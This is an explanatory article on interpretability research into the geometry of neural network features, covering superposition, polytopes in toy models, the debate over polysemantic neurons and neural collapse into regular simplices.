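# Nonlinear Feature Geometry in Neural Networks: Simplices, Tetrahedra, Circles and Curves

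## Features, directions and shapes: the background

Nonlinear feature geometry is the study of the shapes that information takes inside artificial neural networks. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Much of that field assumes that each property a network represents, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, corresponds to one direction in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have since reported structures that look more complex, including triangles and tetrahedra whose corners stand for categories or hidden states, circles of weekdays and months, and helices for numbers. Some of these shapes are consistent with the assumption, while others are harder to reconcile with it.

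### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers, called activations. These are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, so at a late layer the vector holds the sum of the earlier layers' contributions.

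A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. The word has no settled definition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three candidates without firmly committing to any. The paper popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions in activation space and that the amount along a direction gives the feature's strength. If feature i has direction wᵢ and strength xᵢ, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … over all the active features. The network may need a great deal of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is in French, but the hypothesis only requires the last step, from the strengths to the activation, to be linear.

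In a layer with two neurons, the feature "French" might have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the feature "question" the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1, and they meet at a right angle. A text with "French" at strength 3 and "question" at strength 1 produces the activation 3·(0.6, 0.8) + 1·(0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8). The dot product of the activation and a feature's direction, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, recovers that feature's strength: 0.6·2.6 + 0.8·1.8 = 3 for "French" and 0.8·2.6 − 0.6·1.8 = 1 for "question". Each neuron mixes the two features, so neither neuron's value alone gives the strength of either feature. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activation raises "French" to 4 and leaves "question" at 1.

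The idea that features are directions is older than transformers. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But such regularities don't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings scored 75% on a test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. It also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version already has published counterexamples, while the weak one is nearly impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't show that no others are. The survey recommends stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

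Another ambiguity, in the 2022 paper's definition, matters more for shapes. Chris Olah, a co-author, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflated two claims: that a feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which means that they combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Olah cares mostly about addition and scaling. He argues that most existing methods would need little change if some features turned out to need two or three dimensions, but that researchers would have to start over if features turned out not to combine by addition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) splits the hypothesis further, into claims about offsets between activations, about readouts, about sums of directions and about subspaces.

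### Superposition and interference

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly has to track far more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. This causes interference, where one active feature produces a false signal in the readout of another.

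*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features are represented by vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. When one feature is active at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false signals, so the plane can store three features without error if only one is active at a time. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements.

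Interference can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on records of which words occur together, and an overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the networks reconstruct both.

A network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", with representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own vector also picks up 0.6 times the activation of "happy". Reading it along (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so the readout is perfect even though the features' vectors overlap. This method has limits once features outnumber dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k features are active at once, linear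 readouts need a number of dimensions that grows nearly as the square of k, while nonlinear decoding can work with a number proportional to k, both up to logarithmic factors. A layer can therefore hold features as a sum of directions but have too few dimensions for a linear map to recover them.

### Simplices and mixtures

A simplex is the k-dimensional figure spanned by k+1 corners. Two corners give a segment, three give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron. Simplices are the simplest polytopes, which are flat-sided figures in any number of dimensions.

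Every point in a simplex can be written as a weighted average of its corners in exactly one way. The weights, called the point's barycentric coordinates, are never negative and sum to one, so they can be read as probabilities. In a triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0.5, 0.87), the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give the point 0.5·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C, or about (0.40, 0.17). Each weight equals the point's distance from the opposite side as a share of the triangle's height from that side, so this point lies halfway from side BC to corner A and a fifth of the way from side AB to corner C. If the weights are the probabilities of options A, B and C, corner A represents certainty about A, the centre represents complete indecision (one third each), and points on an edge represent cases where one option has probability zero.

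In a regular simplex all corners are equally far apart, and the angle between them, seen from the centre, follows from a short calculation. Let v₁, …, v_K be K vectors of length 1 that run from the centre to the corners. They sum to zero, and every pair has the same dot product c, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Take the dot product of the whole sum with v₁. The term v₁·v₁ contributes 1, each of the other K−1 terms contributes c, and the total must be zero:

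1 + (K−1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K−1).

The K unit vectors pointing from the center of a regular simplex to its corners all have the same pairwise cosine, c = −1/(K−1). Two vectors point in opposite directions (c = −1), three are 120° apart (c = −1/2), and the four of a tetrahedron are about 109.5° apart (c = −1/3). With ten corners the angle is about 96°, and with a thousand it is almost a right angle. No K unit vectors can share a more negative cosine, because the squared length of their sum, K + K(K−1)c, would be negative.

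The same figure also appears when nothing has pushed the directions apart. Subtracting the average of K perpendicular unit vectors from each of them gives vectors with squared length 1 − 1/K and pairwise dot products of −1/K, so the ratio of dot product to squared length is again −1/(K−1). Centring the data therefore turns four perpendicular directions of equal length, about the simplest arrangement the linear representation hypothesis allows, into a regular tetrahedron.

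### Four meanings of "nonlinear geometry"

Papers on the subject use similar words for quite different findings. Some describe features that each have their own direction, with the directions together forming a pattern such as the corners of a tetrahedron. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't restrict the angles between features' directions. The open question is why training produced that pattern rather than another.

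Other papers describe activations that lie in a bounded region, where each point is a mixture of the corners. Each corner represents a possible state, and an activation halfway between two corners represents a probability of one half for each. The main example is the belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates the data, given the tokens seen so far. The activation is still a weighted sum of the corner vectors, but the weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the total of the others.

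A curved manifold is a line or surface in activation space along which a quantity such as temperature or the day of the week varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few such manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, their model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Olah's conditions also allow curved features, but require that scaling a feature change only its intensity. The whole curve must therefore be able to shrink towards zero without changing its meaning, and any change in meaning must involve a change in angle.

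Finally, information can be stored in the magnitude of a vector. Under the linear hypothesis, a vector twice as long means more of the same feature, but in a magnitude code it can mean something else, which violates the scaling condition. Lee and colleagues list one such case, in which a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence token by token with a single running state) encodes token position in concentric layers, like an onion.

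Whether a linear readout works is too weak a test to sort these cases, because a readout can work even when the features are not independent directions. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The readout along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday without error, and the same holds for every other day. But the seven directions share a plane, so they are not independent. Adding the Monday and Thursday vectors gives a short vector pointing midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas adding two independent features would give a state with both days active. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where linear probes give an excellent account of the curved surfaces on which a model represents its estimate of a normal distribution.

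### The tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Most pictures in this literature plot activations along the first two or three of these directions. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, fed the language model Llama 3.1 8B template sentences in which only an age, a temperature, a day or a colour changed, and the plots of one layer's activations show smooth curves. Such plots are a good source of hypotheses because they can show that the chosen inputs vary mainly within a few dimensions and how they are ordered there.

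A flat plot of the first few principal components is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it leaves out the later components. Olah warns against treating these as noise when the early ones look clean, since the later components may hold the distances between nearby points that the network needs. A regular tetrahedron is hard to read in a flat plot for a different reason. It varies equally in all three of its dimensions, so the plot shows it from an arbitrary angle.

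PCA also depends on how length is measured. Yao and colleagues point out that a transformer's queries and keys, the internal vectors that determine which earlier tokens it attends to, can be stretched without changing what the model computes, as long as another part of the model compensates. A circle found in these vectors could therefore just as well have been a long ellipse. A shape may also come straight from the data. Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to a record of which month names occur in which passages of Wikipedia, with no network involved, and got a circle of months.

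A linear probe is a linear map that researchers fit to read a known quantity from activations. A low score does not rule out a linear representation, because the probe may be testing for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues recount an example from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored only 62–75%, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but through a feature that nobody had thought to test. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether later layers use it.

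Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need such a guess. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with non-negative coefficients. Training penalizes it for using too many directions. One SAE found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Since the dictionary consists of directions, an SAE can split a curve among several of them, each representing one part.

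An intervention changes an activation inside a running network and records what happens to the output. For example, turning up the Golden Gate direction made Claude write about the bridge. When a feature has a shape, the informative intervention moves the activation along that shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues shifted a model's hidden state around a circle while it did modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and the answer changed as expected from its position on the circle. Shi and colleagues place this kind of evidence on the fifth of six levels, while a probe reaches the second at most. The sixth level requires an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

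## Tetrahedra and other polytopes in toy models of superposition

The best-understood polytopes in this literature come from very small networks whose features the researchers chose. Elhage and colleagues built these toy models to show that superposition can occur, and found that the overlapping feature directions often formed regular figures such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a toy model, each feature's direction is a column of the weight matrix, so researchers can read it directly without a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

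### The model

A toy model receives a list x of n numbers, compresses it to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and outputs a reconstruction of the original list. Each number xᵢ is the strength of one feature. It equals zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The two steps are:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional hidden layer. The hidden activation h is therefore x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each feature's direction. The model then adds a learned constant to each result, given by the bias b, and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version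 without the ReLU.

The first experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model kept the five most important features on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, and the less important ones were the first to overlap. They initially formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions.

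### Why superposition needs the ReLU

A linear model gains nothing from overlapping directions. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and that each is measured from its average and has variance 1. The linear model's expected error is then the sum of the squared entries of the matrix I − WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix. This sum has two parts:

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

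The first part shrinks as the model represents more features at full length, and the second is the interference between them. Since h has m dimensions, WᵀW has rank at most m. I − WᵀW therefore leaves at least n − m perpendicular directions unchanged, and the error can't fall below n − m. Storing m features on m perpendicular directions reaches that minimum, so overlapping directions can at best match it. If the features differ in importance, keeping the m most important ones is strictly better.

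The ReLU changes this. In the smallest case, a model stores two features in one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The model reconstructs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) exactly. Errors arise only when both features are active. For example, the model reconstructs (0.8, 0.5) as (0.3, 0).

If each feature is active with probability p, both are active with probability p², and sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always guessing the second one's average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4 instead. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is about 0.0008 with sharing and about 0.016 without it. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7.

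Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training ten models at each combination of sparsity and importance for the second feature. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring the feature, sharing the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension. They call this a phase change because the best arrangement switches abruptly where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

For larger models, "Toy Models of Superposition" splits the loss by the number of features active at once. As sparsity rises, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. If only feature i is active, with strength x, output j is ReLU(x·(wᵢ·wⱼ) + bⱼ). With zero bias, the ReLU removes negative interference, so it adds no loss, as with the three features 120° apart. A positive dot product between different features causes a false output, which a slightly negative bias can remove if the output is small.

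The model's task resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how to place electrons on a sphere to minimize the energy of their mutual repulsion. Suppose a fixed number of features have vectors of length 1, all others have vectors of length zero, and the bias is zero. The benefit of representing features is then constant, and only the interference between pairs varies. Training has to spread points over an m-dimensional sphere, as in Thomson's problem, except that the "energy" of a pair is zero once the two vectors are at least 90° apart.

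### The shapes and their dimensionality

The main experiment used n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. Within each model, all features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, but Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity between models. They estimated how many features each model had learned by summing the squared lengths of the vectors wᵢ, since a learned feature has a length near 1 and an unlearned one a length near 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity increased, this number stayed at 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly. In that range, the features formed antipodal pairs.

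That average hides differences between features, so they defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together extend along feature i's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a feature that the model has not learned has D = 0.

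When four unit vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, any two of them have a dot product of −1/3. The numerator of each feature's dimensionality is 1. The denominator is 1 for the feature itself plus (−1/3)² for each of the other three, or 1 + 3/9 = 4/3, so the dimensionality is 3/4. The same calculation for a regular simplex with K corners gives (K − 1)/K, which is 2/3 for a triangle and 1/2 for an antipodal pair.

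The dimensionalities of all the features can never add up to more than m, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Elhage and colleagues observed that they add up to about m when the model packs features efficiently. Features that share a few dimensions equally therefore each receive an equal fraction. The values in the experiment clustered at fractions that match particular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Feature dimensionality | Dot products between unit directions |
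|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −1/3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

A square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45°. It solves the Thomson problem for eight points because the turn moves the corners of the two faces further apart than they are in a cube.

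### How a tetrahedron stores four features

The directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3 to give it length 1, form a regular tetrahedron. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h = w₁. The dot products of h with the four directions are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 0 and 0. This reconstruction is exact, as it is at any other strength, because all four dot products scale together.

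Suppose the first two features are both active at strength 1. The hidden activation is w₁ + w₂ = (2, 0, 0)/√3. The readout is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for each active feature and −1/3 − 1/3 = −2/3 for each inactive feature, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output is therefore nonzero for only the two active features, but at two thirds of their true strength. With three features active at strength 1, each is read as 1/3, and with all four active the vectors cancel and every output is zero. When strengths are unequal, the output for a weaker active feature can also be zero. For example, if the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.2, the second readout is 0.2 − 1/3, which is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

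Some of these errors come from the decoder rather than the tetrahedron. The hidden activation changes whenever the four strengths change, except when all of them rise or fall by the same amount. If at least one feature is inactive, a decoder can therefore recover the strengths by subtracting the smallest of the four readouts from each of them and multiplying by 3/4. For the two active features above, this gives the correct strength, 3/4 · (2/3 + 2/3) = 1. The toy model's decoder can't do this because it applies the ReLU to each readout separately.

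This also explains why a simplex suits sparse data. Centring perpendicular directions turns them into a regular simplex and loses only the direction in which all features are active together. Sparse inputs rarely have all features active, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, losing this direction does less harm than losing any other.

### Why large models contain many small shapes

The clusters in the experiment correspond to small figures in one, two or three dimensions, which occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Geometers call this combination a tegum product. A model with 30 hidden dimensions could in principle form a single 30-dimensional polytope instead.

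Some solutions of the ordinary Thomson problem have the same structure. The solution for five points on a sphere is a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the equator and one point at each pole. If its five features shared the three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at 3/5 but found points at 2/3 and 1/2, which match a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces.

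They suggest that perpendicular subspaces help because features in different subspaces don't interfere. In an arrangement of ten tetrahedra, each feature can be disturbed by only three others, so two or more rarely disturb it at once.

Another reason comes from linear algebra. Suppose no two feature vectors have a positive dot product, so that a single active feature never causes a false output. The vectors must then divide into mutually perpendicular groups, and a group that spans k dimensions can contain at most k + 1 vectors. In 30 dimensions, a single group can hold only 31 features. Ten groups of three dimensions can hold 40, for example as ten tetrahedra, and thirty groups of one dimension can hold 60 as antipodal pairs. With more than 60 features, some dot products must be positive. In the table, only the pentagon and the square antiprism have more than two features per dimension,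 and they are also the only shapes with positive dot products.

Which of these shapes a model learns depends on how often features are active at the same time. Antipodal pairs fit more features into each dimension than tetrahedra do, but two equally active features in a pair cancel completely, while two in a tetrahedron each keep two thirds of their strength. As features become sparser, this interference occurs less often, and the benefit of fitting more features into each dimension outweighs it.

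The same fractions appear during training. In a model that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw individual features jump from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time as these jumps. They suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models are made up of many such small jumps.

### Features that differ or occur together

Real features are neither equally common nor independent, so "Toy Models of Superposition" also tests less uniform data. Five features that are each active 5% of the time form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The paper varies how often one of them is active. The other four move away from that feature as it becomes more common and towards it as it becomes rarer. Once it is rare enough, its vector shrinks to zero and the pentagon collapses into two perpendicular antipodal pairs. The collapse occurs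 where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross, so it is another phase change. Training in two dimensions often missed the best arrangement, so the clean pictures show only the lowest-loss run out of several for each model.

Correlation changes which features share a shape. If there is room, training places features that tend to be active together on perpendicular directions. With less room, it places them close together, so that their interference is positive. This can help, as Prieto and colleagues found for "December" and "Christmas". With still less room, it merges them. For two correlated features a and b, the model then stores only their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up on opposing directions, where interference adds least to the loss.

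In an experiment with six features in three correlated pairs, the features formed a hexagon when they were very sparse, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged into its principal component, until the model was doing the same thing as PCA.

In larger toy models with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to each other, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. If language models do the same, the features active in one kind of text might barely overlap, and PCA on that text alone could be safer than PCA on all text. But studying only a narrow set of related inputs could also miss the polytopes entirely, because the features would overlap with ones that those inputs don't activate.

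### In what sense this is nonlinear

Every feature in these models is still a direction, and the features meet both of Olah's conditions, addition and scaling; only the decoding is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues find that for two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it as the features become sparser. For a tetrahedron of independent, equally variable features, the best linear decoder explains three quarters. In regular shapes like these, the fraction of variance that the best linear decoder explains equals the feature dimensionality.

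The four weight vectors are arranged as a tetrahedron, but the activations don't fill it. With one active feature, h lies on one of four lines that run from the centre towards the corners. If every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 occurs, the activations fill a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. In a simplex of probabilities, by contrast, the activations do fill the figure. A plot of activations could therefore distinguish the two cases, although both involve a tetrahedron.

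### Evidence from other models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. Their main experiment treats all features alike and trains the network only to copy its input. In a language model, by contrast, some features are far more common than others, and layers compute new features as well as storing old ones.

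*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up, which is algebraically the same as feature dimensionality. In the paper's toy model, the most important features tend to get a dimension each, less important features share dimensions, and the least important get none. The best arrangements again divide features into mutually perpendicular blocks. Because the size of the blocks differs between architectures, the division into separate subspaces looks more general than the tetrahedra.

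Liu, Liu and Gore looked for superposition in real language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025). A language model's output layer has one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of this vector with the final activation determines the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. In several families of open models, the average squared overlap between these vectors, scaled to length 1, fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

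This is good evidence that the vectors overlap, but not that they form polytopes. The average squared overlap of many unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions is close to 1/m whether they are scattered at random or grouped into regular figures. Detecting tetrahedra would require the whole distribution of overlaps, which for separate tetrahedra would consist of zeros and a small number of values at −1/3.

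The output layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions, or about 65 per dimension. If each token counts as one feature, the average feature dimensionality can be at most about 0.015. Separate tetrahedra hold only 4/3 features per dimension, and square antiprisms hold only 8/3. The output layer therefore has far too many tokens per dimension for all of them to form the shapes that dominate the toy models, though small groups of tokens could still do so. Tokens also don't correspond exactly to features, since the vectors for "cat" and "cats" presumably have much in common.

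### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

Many researchers came to believe in superposition because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread these examples. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce the original evidence.

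One InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the common element is a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. In *Zoom In* (2020), which Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

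He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he counts 99–100% as easily interpretable in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable, though neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If unrelated features shared neurons because of a lack of room, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed unrelated features.

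Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This differs from superposition in the toy models, where the features that share a tetrahedron are independent and any other four could share it equally well.

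His figures for language models are more tentative. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to comparing this 90% with the 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable in Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI.

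Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives figures of 1.7% in 2023 and about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons now, both for the same network, GPT-2 XL. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the earlier project counted neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in their activity. The new figure uses an easier standard, counting neurons with one main meaning.

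Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reported. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also objected, in the Hindustan Times article, that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Geometrically, a feature can be a direction across many neurons that each have a clear meaning of their own.

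Other work supports the narrower claim that neurons are usable units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a transformer's MLPs (the layers in which each neuron applies its own nonlinearity) are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders learn. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that these neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

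Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promoted the word "John", which answers the Gospel question and is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper.

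*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that weren't visible in individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This suggests that at least some of the model's features don't correspond to individual neurons. The evidence for superposition isn't decisive, because a sparse autoencoder can also divide one broad feature into several narrow ones.

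Neither side's evidence tests the polytopes directly, because polysemanticity and superposition are different. In the two-neuron example, the features "French" and "question" were perpendicular, yet both neurons were polysemantic. The toy models with tetrahedra have no nonlinearity in the hidden layer, so rotating all their feature vectors together doesn't change the outputs. In the coordinates used above, every hidden unit responds to all four features, but a rotation would change those responses without changing the tetrahedron's shape. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, features tended to line up with neurons. Some neurons then represented a single feature and others several, depending on sparsity.

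The polytope models therefore resemble a transformer's residual stream more than its MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in models that are using most of their capacity. She thinks that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites results from a Goodfire method for breaking trained weights into components, which show fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs. If she is right, features could form polytopes in the residual stream even if the neurons were perfectly clean. Checking whether they do requires the angles between the model's actual features, which are usually unknown in a trained network, as Shi and colleagues note. Sparse autoencoders can supply candidate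 features, but when they split one feature into several, they also change the angles.

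## Simplices of categories in image classifiers and language models

Image classifiers avoid the problem of unknown features because their datasets come with labelled categories. Researchers can average a network's activations over each category's training images and measure the angles between the averages. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that these averages approach the corners of a regular simplex late in training, a process they named neural collapse. It is unrelated to model collapse, the decline of generative models that train on their own output (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026). Later work looked for similar figures among word categories in language models, where a simplex turned out to be much weaker evidence.

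### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of an image classifier turns each image into an activation h. A linear classifier then computes a score for each class c, w_c·h + b_c, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When a network first classifies all its training images correctly, these probabilities are still below one, so further training can still lower the loss. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. They observed four trends in it:

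- Activations of images from the same class converge on their class average, so the variation within classes becomes negligible.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C−1), the value for a regular simplex.
- The classifier's weight vectors w_c become proportional to the class averages.
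- The network's decisions approach a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose average is nearest to the activation.

With four classes, the second trend produces a regular tetrahedron. Any four corners of a larger regular simplex are equally far apart, so once collapse is complete, any four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photographs) also form a regular tetrahedron. Its centre differs from the average of all ten classes.

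Papyan and colleagues tested three network architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the thousand photographic categories of ImageNet. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and, for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, kept the one with the lowest final test error. During training, the lengths and angles became more uniform, and the cosines moved towards −1/(C−1).

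The first two trends imply the other two, so the four are not independent evidence. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the activations have collapsed to the corners of a regular simplex, the best linear classifier must have weights proportional to the class averages and follow the nearest-average rule. The proof covers both squared error and the classifier that gradient descent reaches on cross-entropy when the activations are fixed.

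### Why late training favours a regular simplex

Collapse lowers the training loss in a simplified model where training can place each image's activation anywhere, subject only to a penalty on long activations and large classifier weights. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the activation, so replacing all the activations of a class with their average can't raise the average cross-entropy for that class. Averaging also lowers the penalty on activation length.

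Two arrangements of the class averages can both classify every image correctly and still have different losses. Suppose there are four classes, each weight vector points in the same direction as its class average, and the product of the two lengths is 6. If the four directions are perpendicular, the correct class scores 6 and the others score 0, which gives a loss of log(1 + 3e⁻⁶), or about 0.0074. If they form a regular tetrahedron, the correct class scores 6 and the others score −2, which gives a loss of log(1 + 3e⁻⁸), or about 0.0010, roughly a seventh as much.

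Centring removes part of the length of perpendicular vectors. That part adds the same amount to every class's score, so it does not affect the probabilities. In a tetrahedron, the vectors' full length separates the classes. The angles should also be equal, because the loss falls exponentially with the gap between scores and, when small, comes mostly from the closest pairs of classes.

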